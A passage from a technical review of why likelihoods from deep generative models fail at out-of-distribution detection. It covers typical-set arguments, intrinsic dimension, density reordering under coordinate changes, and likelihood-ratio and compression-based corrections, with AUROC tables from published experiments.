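They illustrate the idea with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component is a disc with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other component has a tiny weight δ and is a needle with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density is higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the disc whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the density at the needle's centre is a thousand times higher, yet only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

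The disc is almost two-dimensional and the needle almost one-dimensional. Kamkari and colleagues use the term local intrinsic dimension for the number of directions in which one can move away from a point without leaving the region where the model concentrates its probability. If that region has dimension k, the probability within a small distance R of the point grows roughly in proportion to R^k. High density at a point with low dimension therefore suggests that there is little probability nearby. If the outliers are more complex than the training data, however, a model that gave them high density would also give them substantial probability, and would generate them.

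For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a small threshold in the Jacobian of the map that turns noise into images. These values measure how far the map stretches each direction of the noise. For a diffusion model, the researchers add slight noise to an image many times and record the direction in which the network would move each noisy copy. These directions are roughly perpendicular to the region of high density, so counting the independent ones gives the number of dimensions the region lacks.

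Their detector rejects an input if either its likelihood or its estimated dimension is low. The table gives the AUROC of likelihood alone and of this detector.

| Training set | Outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two-part | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
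| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The test corrects the standard failures but helps little in detecting CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10. Dimension alone would not be enough, since it detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 0.014 for a flow trained on SVHN.

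The figures for the two-part test somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues count the best pair for each rate, which they can identify only because they know the outliers. By construction, the result cannot be worse than likelihood alone. In the standard dataset pairings that they broke down by score, the combined AUROC equals that of the better single score. A deployed detector would have to fix both thresholds in advance and accept false alarms from each. The dimension estimate is also sensitive to the threshold for singular values, which the researchers chose by matching a separate estimate from the training images. With a fixed threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.936 to 0.730.

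The two-part test also works on samples from the flow itself, whose low likelihoods cannot be explained by poor fit. When Kamkari and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with these samples, the AUROC for separating them from SVHN by likelihood fell to 0.014, while the two-part test reached 0.950.

### Changing the entropy with noise

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding independent Gaussian noise to SVHN images. The noise raises the entropy of the distribution, so it should lower the images' likelihood relative to the training images. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily as the noise increased. It approached 1 at a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels.

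This fits the entropy explanation but does not rule out others, because the noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours and can increase the outliers' divergence from the model. Kim and Yoon prove a lower bound on the training images' advantage that grows with the noise, but the proof uses only the fact that this divergence cannot be negative.

A practical detector can't add noise only to the outliers, since it doesn't know which inputs they are. Kim and Yoon therefore scale the noise by how unfamiliar an image looks. They compute features with ResNet-152, another classifier trained on ImageNet, and find the highest cosine similarity λ between the test image and any training image. They then add noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) and use the flow's likelihood of the noisy image as the score. In a second version, they give the flow only the noise, at a quarter of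 the strength. The table gives the AUROC of each version with a residual flow, and of λ alone.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
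| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kim and Yoon conclude from the noise-only results that entropy, rather than what an image depicts, determines the order of likelihoods. A simpler reading is that the flow in effect recovers λ with some error, because when it receives only noise, its output can depend on the image only through λ. Similarity on its own did at least as well as the noisy image on nine of the ten pairs they tested. The features from ResNet-152 seem to account for nearly all of the performance, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method beats similarity.

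To find out whether the flow can add anything, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated normal inputs from outliers only moderately well. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, these numbers alone had an AUROC of 0.759, and using them to set the noise for the flow raised it to 0.816. The unmodified likelihood scored 0.997 on the same pair, so the poorly scaled noise made the flow much worse. All three pairings in this test used SVHN for training, where likelihood already works, so the test does not establish that the flow would help on the pairs where likelihood fails.

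Another of their experiments suggests that entropy is not a complete explanation. They used pure Gaussian noise as the outliers and increased its strength. A Glow trained on SVHN began to detect the noise at lower strengths than one trained on CIFAR-10, as expected from the datasets' entropies. But a Glow trained on CelebA behaved much like the SVHN model, even though Kim and Yoon consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's. They attribute the difference to the divergence term.

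### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts of entropy, neighbouring pixels and thin regions are largely compatible because they deal with different parts of the problem. Entropy determines how much likelihood simple images could gain if the model described them well. According to the work on coupling layers, flows at least do describe them fairly well, because the local patterns they learn are common to most images. Kamkari and colleagues regard that work as complementary to their own. The coupling-layer work explains why the thin regions of high density contain real images such as house numbers, and their analysis explains why the model almost never generates such images.

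Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would also fail. According to the entropy argument, it could if the training distribution gives the outliers some density. Kamkari and colleagues find it far more plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common. In that case, a perfect model would give SVHN's house numbers zero density, so the failure must come from an error in the model. But the error can be confined to so little volume that the model is accurate almost everywhere else, and training on CIFAR-10 alone would do almost nothing to correct it.

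## Typical sets and the limits of a perfect density model

Better models cannot make Bishop's rule work if even a perfect density model would give house numbers high likelihood. The main argument that a perfect model could do this is based on where the probability lies in high-dimensional distributions.

### Where a Gaussian puts its samples

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image, has its highest density at the origin. Its log-density at x is −½‖x‖² plus a constant, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. Each coordinate has an average square of 1, so the squared distance of a sample averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Almost every sample therefore lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin, close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The log-density at the origin is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, yet the probability of drawing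 a sample within 50 units of the origin is less than 10⁻¹³.

Volume again outweighs density, because between radii of 50 and 55.4 the density falls by a factor of e²⁸⁶ while the enclosed volume grows by a factor of e³¹⁶.

The thin shell that holds nearly all the Gaussian's probability is called its typical set. Other high-dimensional distributions behave similarly, and *Bayesian inference* (2024) notes that random draws from them are unlikely to resemble the mode, the point of highest density. Image generators show the same effect. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* introduces a special sampler to obtain high-density images, because the usual samplers do not produce them. *StressDream* (2026) reports that when a video model starts from high-density noise outside the typical set, people in the video become blurry or turn into vehicles.

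### The typicality test

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that images of house numbers lie in a region of high density but outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10, as the origin does for a high-dimensional Gaussian. If so, a detector should reject inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

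Their test uses a standard definition from information theory. Let H be the model's entropy, the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. A batch of M inputs is typical if its average −log p(x) is within ε of H. By the law of large numbers, a large batch of independent samples from the model is almost certain to be typical. For a single input and a standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½|3,072 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes the shell. One input is enough here because its 3,072 independent coordinates act like a large batch. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, so single photographs need not have such a narrow range of likelihoods.

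The test has five steps:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from a validation set of normal images.
3. For each batch, compute the distance between its average of −log p(x) and the estimate of H.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
5. Reject a new batch of M images if its distance exceeds the threshold.

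The table gives the fraction of outlier batches that the test rejected. NotMNIST consists of images of letters. The test also wrongly rejected up to 5% of normal batches.

| Model and training set | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
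| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With batches of ten, the test detects both standard failures. Larger batches help because averaging over M images shrinks the random spread by a factor of √M but leaves the difference in means unchanged. But in these experiments, every image in a batch came from the same data set. A single house number among nine normal photographs would shift the batch's average by only a tenth as much.

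Larger batches cannot help if the outliers have the same average likelihood as normal images. This is why the test misses NotMNIST under PixelCNN. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the entropy estimate than the average for the CelebA test images, so no threshold could have worked. With CIFAR-10 for training and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the test rejected only about 20% of batches even at M = 150.

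The likelihood value also omits information that the model contains. One method that Nalisnick and colleagues used for comparison uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. Under PixelCNN, it rejected every NotMNIST batch of ten but only 27% of the MNIST batches, whereas the typicality test rejected every MNIST batch.

Step 1 departs from the definition because it averages over training images rather than the model's own samples. The researchers also tried using samples, but with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, that version rejected no NotMNIST batches at M = 10 or M = 25. They attribute this to the wider spread of likelihoods among the samples. The test that works therefore compares new images with the training data rather than with the model's typical set, though the two comparisons would be the same for a perfect model.

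### Testing single images

A classifier usually has to accept or reject one image at a time. One way to do this with a flow is to map the image to noise and check whether the result lies near the Gaussian shell. This method did poorly even on batches in experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) questions why typicality should be judged by distance from the origin, which is only one property of noise. Another is the average of the coordinates, which should be near 0. The origin is typical by that measure. A vector of 3,072 ones lies exactly on the shell, but its average is 55 standard deviations from 0.

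In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) propose a test for structure that a model fails to predict. They treat an image as a sequence of values, predict each value with an autoregressive model, subtract the prediction from the actual value, and divide by the usual size of the error. If the model predicts normal images well, their residuals are white noise, meaning they are uncorrelated. On an outlier, the model misses some of the structure, which remains in the residuals. For example, the residuals of a celebrity's face show the facial structure more clearly under a model trained on CIFAR-10 than under one trained on faces.

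To measure this, they use the Box–Pierce statistic from the study of time series:

Q = d(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

Here d is the number of values in the image and ρ_l is the correlation between residuals l places apart. For independent Gaussian noise, Q averages about L. With ten terms it would average 10, and a correlation of only 0.1 in one of them would add about 31. Q includes only the separations that compare a pixel with those directly above it, because the others mostly add noise. The test requires accurate average predictions but not an accurate density.

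They compared this test with the ordinary likelihood and with a two-sided version that rejects images whose likelihood is far from the median. The two-sided version is essentially the typicality test for M = 1. They computed all three scores with deep autoregressive models and with a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The table gives the AUROC for single images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

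| Training set | Outliers | Deep, likelihood | Deep, two-sided | Deep, white noise | Gaussian, likelihood | Gaussian, two-sided | Gaussian, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
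| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The two-sided test corrects the inversions, but its results are mostly moderate. It does worse than plain likelihood at detecting faces with a model trained on CIFAR-10, because it also rejects normal photographs with unusually high likelihood. In the flow-matching experiments of Bomatter and colleagues, the single-image typicality test fell below chance on the same task. The white noise test beats the two-sided test in ten of the twelve comparisons.

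The Gaussian model shows the standard failure at least as strongly as the deep models, so the failure does not require deep networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the geometry of high-dimensional distributions rather than a defect of deep models. But a single Gaussian fits photographs poorly, so this result does not show that an accurate density would fail too.

The success of the white noise test with a Gaussian model also reveals a weakness in the benchmarks. With this model, the test uses only linear correlations between pixels, so the data sets must differ in simple textures as well as in content. Wang and colleagues therefore tested CIFAR-10 against only the CIFAR-100 classes that do not resemble any CIFAR-10 class. The white noise test had an AUROC of just 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model, but 0.84 with a linear model applied to the part of each image that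 a variational autoencoder could not reconstruct. On artificial images with subtler differences in content, the white noise test no longer had a consistent advantage. They concluded that it may be best to design such tests for particular problems, using knowledge of the likely outliers.

### Changing the coordinates

Järve and colleagues illustrated that a smooth change of scale can reverse which of two points has the higher density. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that densities can be reordered this way almost without limit.

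One argument starts from the principle that an invertible change of coordinates should not affect which inputs are outliers, at least for a detector with unlimited data. The change loses no information and does not alter the object that the input describes. An ideal classifier satisfies this principle, since it could undo the change and give the same answers as before.

Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let x follow a standard Gaussian with density φ(x), and let u = Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of drawing a value below x. The slope of Φ at x is φ(x). By the change-of-variables formula, the density of u is the density of x divided by this slope, or φ(x)/φ(x) = 1, so u is uniform between 0 and 1.

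In the original coordinate, the density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, about 3,000 times lower. The same two points become u = 0.5 and u = 0.99997, and both have density 1. A density threshold cannot separate them, and neither can the typicality test, because −log p(u) equals the entropy, 0, at every point. The construction extends to many dimensions by transforming each coordinate with its cumulative distribution function conditional on the earlier ones.

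Le Lan and Dinh then show how to make the density match almost any score s(x), provided that it is continuous and bounded below by a positive number. They replace x with a new coordinate z whose slope is p(x)/s(x), since dividing p(x) by this slope leaves s(x). For the Gaussian, suppose s(x) is 0.1 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 1 elsewhere, with the steps smoothed slightly. The new coordinate stretches the centre and squeezes the tails. A threshold of 0.5 on the new density would reject the 38% of inputs nearest the mean and accept x = 4. With many dimensions, changing one coordinate in this way is enough.

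Requiring a familiar distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a continuous, invertible map that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map rotates a small region in which the probability is uniform. Two perfect flows could therefore turn the same data into the same Gaussian noise, yet one could place a particular image on the shell and the other could place it near the origin.

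Nobody would choose such contrived maps for a real detector, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that ordinary pixel values are also somewhat arbitrary, since they depend on camera settings, image processing and downsampling, which were not designed for outlier detection. They also construct an example with ordinary pixel colours, in which most pixels are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a range of colours with a thousand times the volume of the white range, so black and white have the same density. The grey pixels have a density ten times lower. A density threshold would therefore flag only the grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones.

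Le Lan and Dinh prove that knowing the true density is not enough to identify outliers. They do not show that pixel values are a bad choice of coordinates for any particular pair of data sets, so their result alone cannot explain why CIFAR-10 models fail on SVHN.

### No detector works against every outlier

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a limit that applies even when the coordinates are fixed. For any score that a detector computes from a single input, even with perfect knowledge of the normal distribution, some distribution of outliers gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The main condition is that different inputs can share the same score.

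The proof constructs an outlier distribution by grouping the normal inputs by score. Within some groups, it makes certain inputs rarer and others more common, but leaves each group's total probability unchanged. The outliers therefore follow a different distribution from the normal inputs but have the same distribution of scores, so any threshold rejects both at the same rate.

Under a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, a point's likelihood depends only on its distance from the origin. Suppose every sample is moved to a point on a diagonal line at the same distance. A person would immediately see the difference between the original round cloud and the line, but their likelihoods have the same distribution. The typicality test also fails to distinguish them because it uses only the likelihood.

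The theorem rules out the claim that one score is best for outliers in general, but it allows for a detector that works on the outliers a system will meet. For example, a score that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would detect outliers on the diagonal line, although it would miss others. Detecting some kinds of outlier means missing others, so comparisons between detectors mean little unless researchers specify the outliers.

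### Whether the model is wrong

The outliers in this proof all lie within the support of the normal distribution, the region where its density is above zero. The typical-set explanation likewise requires the true CIFAR-10 distribution to overlap with SVHN. Like Kamkari and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues find this implausible and attribute the failure to errors in the models. They would not expect a house number even in an infinite sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution.

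They support this partly by pointing out that, if there were overlap, no detector could separate the two data sets perfectly. This is true but a weak objection, because the error could be tiny. In the Gaussian example, suppose that all the outliers lie within 50 units of the origin. These outliers are inside the support, and even a perfect model gives them higher density than it gives normal samples. Yet a detector that rejected everything in that ball would wrongly reject fewer than one normal input in 10¹³.

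Overlap would also allow a wrong model to detect outliers better than the true one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a published Glow model as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it distinguished the published model's samples from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

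*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* has a simpler example, in which normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the normal inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. A Gaussian model with its mean far below zero fits the normal inputs very poorly, but it ranks larger values of x as more anomalous, which gives the best possible AUROC of 0.921. A wrong model can therefore detect outliers better than the true density in an ordinary situation, so this implication does not count against overlap either.

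Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In 3,072 independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads, the typical sequences have about 768 tails. The all-heads sequence is therefore not typical, although it is 3⁷⁶⁸ times more probable than any sequence with exactly 768 tails. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable, so size and probability alone give no reason to exclude the all-heads sequence. Excluding it makes sense only if one expects outliers to look like that, an assumption that doesn't follow from the coin probabilities.

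The strongest part of their case is that a very small error would be enough. Suppose the normal distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability to 100 outliers. Each outlier then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any normal image. The average log-likelihood of normal images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, and only one in 10,000 of the model's samples is an outlier. Neither the likelihood of test images nor the quality of the samples would reveal the problem.

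Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows can separate two data sets when training penalises high likelihood on one of them. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. The AUROC for detecting MNIST images rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Good performance on images like the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model's density is accurate elsewhere.

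Experiments in which the true distribution is known show directly that learned models have errors. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020), nearly all samples from the true distribution lay in the typical set of each learned model, but only about 40% of the models' samples lay in the true typical set. The models had assigned probability to regions without data. This is expected from maximum-likelihood training, which penalises low density on real data much more than it penalises some probability in other regions.

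An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the other side. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and fitted a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model to 80,000 of its samples. To make outliers, they set half of the autoencoder's hidden variables to zero, where their density is highest. The true model and both fitted models gave these outliers higher likelihood than normal samples. A correct density can therefore rank image-like outliers above normal samples. However, the researchers built these outliers to lie near the mode of the true distribution, and nobody knows whether images of house numbers lie near the mode of the CIFAR-10 distribution.

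The energy-based model separated the two groups much less than the true density did, so it was inaccurate on the outliers. Some energy-based models give SVHN lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues caution against taking this as proof that these models' densities are better.

Both explanations predict that typicality tests will succeed, so their success does not settle the dispute. If models mistakenly give outliers too much likelihood, a test that rejects unusually high likelihoods will correct for the mistake, whether or not the true distribution also gives outliers high likelihood.

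Zhang and colleagues also use disjoint supports to answer Le Lan and Dinh. A change of coordinates can't raise a density of zero, so outliers outside the support remain detectable. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make both densities positive everywhere. They also doubt that intuition is a good guide to whether two sets of images overlap in so many dimensions.

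The point about noise is correct, but it does not make the true density of house numbers high. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from the closest CIFAR-10 image by ten levels in each of its 3,072 values. Its log-density would be roughly 150,000 nats lower than that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 Glow assigns house numbers a log-density about 2,300 nats higher. For this pair of datasets, model error seems the more likely explanation, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot test whether the supports are disjoint.

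Both groups nevertheless conclude that a detector needs an explicit assumption about the outliers. Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the input's density by its density under a second distribution that represents the outliers. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the example with normal inputs around 0 and outliers around 2, the correct ratio has the best possible AUROC, 0.921. But if the outliers are actually around −2, the same ratio scores 0.079, while the plain density still scores 0.855.

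## Likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity

Dividing an input's density by its density under the outlier distribution requires knowing that distribution, and usually nobody does. A common substitute is a reference model r(x) that captures what normal inputs and outliers share, such as the smooth patches found in most images. The likelihood ratio score is

log p(x) − log r(x)

and a low score marks an outlier. If a large black background adds 1,000 nats to both log-likelihoods, it has no effect on the score.

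As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem noted, the outliers' entropy cancels on average in this subtraction. For outliers with distribution Q, the average score is KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p), and the same formula holds for normal inputs. If p fits normal inputs well, and the reference r fits outliers at least as well as it fits normal inputs, outliers will have a lower average score. Whether a reference meets this condition depends on the outliers.

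A reference can improve the detection of some outliers and worsen it for others, as the earlier Gaussian example shows. Normal inputs had 3,072 dimensions with standard deviation 1, and outliers with standard deviation 0.8 had a log-likelihood 553 nats higher. With a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.9 as the reference, the score averages 37 for normal inputs and −93 for these outliers, which ranks them correctly. But outliers with standard deviation 1.25, which plain likelihood detects easily, average 239, so they score as more normal than the normal inputs.

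### Noisy copies of the training data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to identify bacteria from short fragments of DNA. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier trained on known bacteria would often encounter outliers. They trained an autoregressive model on fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. As an outlier score, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the proportion of bases that were G or C, which is only weakly related to whether a fragment comes from a known class.

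To remove such effects, the researchers treat an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which they assume to be independent. In a picture of a shirt, these are the empty space and the shirt. The score then splits into two differences:

[log p(x_B) − log r(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log r(x_S)]

If both models describe the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero. Nobody needs to label which pixels are background, as long as r learns the background but not the shirt. Ren and colleagues build r as follows:

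1. In copies of the training inputs, change each value with probability μ to a different value chosen at random.
2. Train a model with the same architecture as p on these copies, optionally with a penalty on large weights.

The random changes destroy specific patterns but largely preserve overall statistics. Values of μ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most experiments. The table gives the AUROC with PixelCNN++ for images and the autoregressive DNA model for bacteria.

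| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Bacteria known before 2011 | Bacteria found after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

The ratio corrects both standard failures on images. The improvement on bacteria is smaller, but the ratio still beat an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which scored 0.695. New bacteria were harder to detect when they were more closely related to the known ones.

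The noisy copies are not simply stand-ins for outliers. When Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish clothing images from their noisy copies, its AUROC on MNIST was only 0.455.

The method brings in outside knowledge through the type and amount of noise. The researchers chose these settings using other outliers: images of letters for the MNIST test, greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA test. Letters look much like digits, so this tuning probably supplied useful information about the test outliers. The researchers also found that simulated outliers could be used for tuning when no real ones are available.

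### Compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, avoid training a reference model by using an ordinary image compressor. A lossless compressor that stores an image in n bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x)

where D is the number of input values and L(x) is the compressed length in bits per dimension. This is the likelihood ratio divided by D, with the sign reversed, so a high S marks an outlier.

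The idea came from the observation that images that compress well tend to get high likelihoods. Across 12 data sets, the correlation between an image's compressed length and its log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. In a controlled test, the researchers simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood of the images rose steadily as they became simpler.

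Suppose a photograph and an image of a house number have the average likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for such images with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and a compressor stores the photograph in 4.40 bits per dimension and the house number in 2.90.

| | Photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| Compressed length | 4.40 | 2.90 |
| S | −0.94 | −0.51 |

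The house number has the higher likelihood, but it also has the higher S, so the score correctly ranks it as more anomalous. The model improves on the compressor by 0.94 bits per dimension for the photograph and by 0.51 for the house number. If the compressor had needed 3.50 bits per dimension for the house number, S would have been −1.11 and the ranking would have been wrong.

The choice of compressor matters just as much in real tests. The table gives the AUROC of S with Glow and three compressors.

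| Training set | Outliers | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

FLIF, the most modern of the three, almost always produced the smallest files, but JPEG2000 detected outliers better on two of these four pairs. Serrà and colleagues call their score parameter-free, but a user still has to choose a compressor without knowing which will suit the outliers.

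These figures are also somewhat too high, because they compare outliers with the images the model was trained on. With Glow and FLIF, S separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618, when it should have been about 0.5. Part of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 may therefore come only from those images being new to the model. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with PNG as the compressor and with normal images from the test set. The AUROC was 0.754 on SVHN and 0.573 on CIFAR-100.

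### A flow trained on general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues wanted a reference that learns the same local patterns as the main model. They first tested how much of a flow's likelihood is specific to its training data. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a large general collection ranked images in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96. Small flows trained only on 8 × 8 pixel patches gave rankings that correlated above 0.95 with those of the full models.

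They also combined pairs of images by taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and its phase, or alignment, from the other. The combined image looks more like the one that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths and less than 0.05 with that of the other image.

These local patterns matter less in a network that does not favour neighbouring pixels. A fully connected version of Glow fitted FashionMNIST much worse than the usual convolutional version (4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9), but its likelihood was much better at detecting MNIST (an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.15).

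The reference model is a Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. The main model is a copy of it, fine-tuned on the normal images. The table compares the Glow reference with PNG and with a PixelCNN++ trained on the same collection. The main model is a Glow in every comparison. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | PNG | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
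|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The general Glow improves on plain likelihood in every row, but it barely helps detect CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on CIFAR-100. PNG makes detection much worse for the model trained on SVHN, where plain likelihood was already nearly perfect. Schirrmeister and colleagues note that earlier tests of likelihood ratios left out such cases.

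A better density model is not necessarily a better reference. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR images much better than Glow, but its advantage is smaller on house numbers (SVHN). Subtracting its log-likelihood therefore lowers the scores of normal CIFAR-10 photographs more than those of house numbers. When the main model was also a PixelCNN++, the same reference raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.126 to 0.944.

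The outside knowledge is a large collection of images, ideally one that covers the likely outliers. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image counted as normal and three other types as outliers. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533, and a reference trained on general photographs raised it to 0.683. A reference trained on all four types of scan reached 0.783, but its training data included the outlier types.

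If no suitable collection exists, the researchers suggest using only part of the flow's likelihood. Their Glow model processes an image at three scales, setting aside some of its output at each of the first two and passing on the rest. The log-likelihood is the sum of the contributions from each scale. The early contributions make up most of the total and mostly reflect local patterns, while the last reflects the overall content. When the researchers swapped the last-scale output between two images, the object in the picture also changed.

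For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the last contribution alone had an AUROC of 0.929 on SVHN, 0.600 on CIFAR-100 and 0.828 on LSUN. It performs slightly worse than the ratio with the general Glow but requires no extra data. The method still assumes that outliers differ from normal images in content rather than texture.

### Refitting an autoencoder

These corrections are less reliable for variational autoencoders. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, propose a score that compares the model with a version of itself adjusted to the test image:

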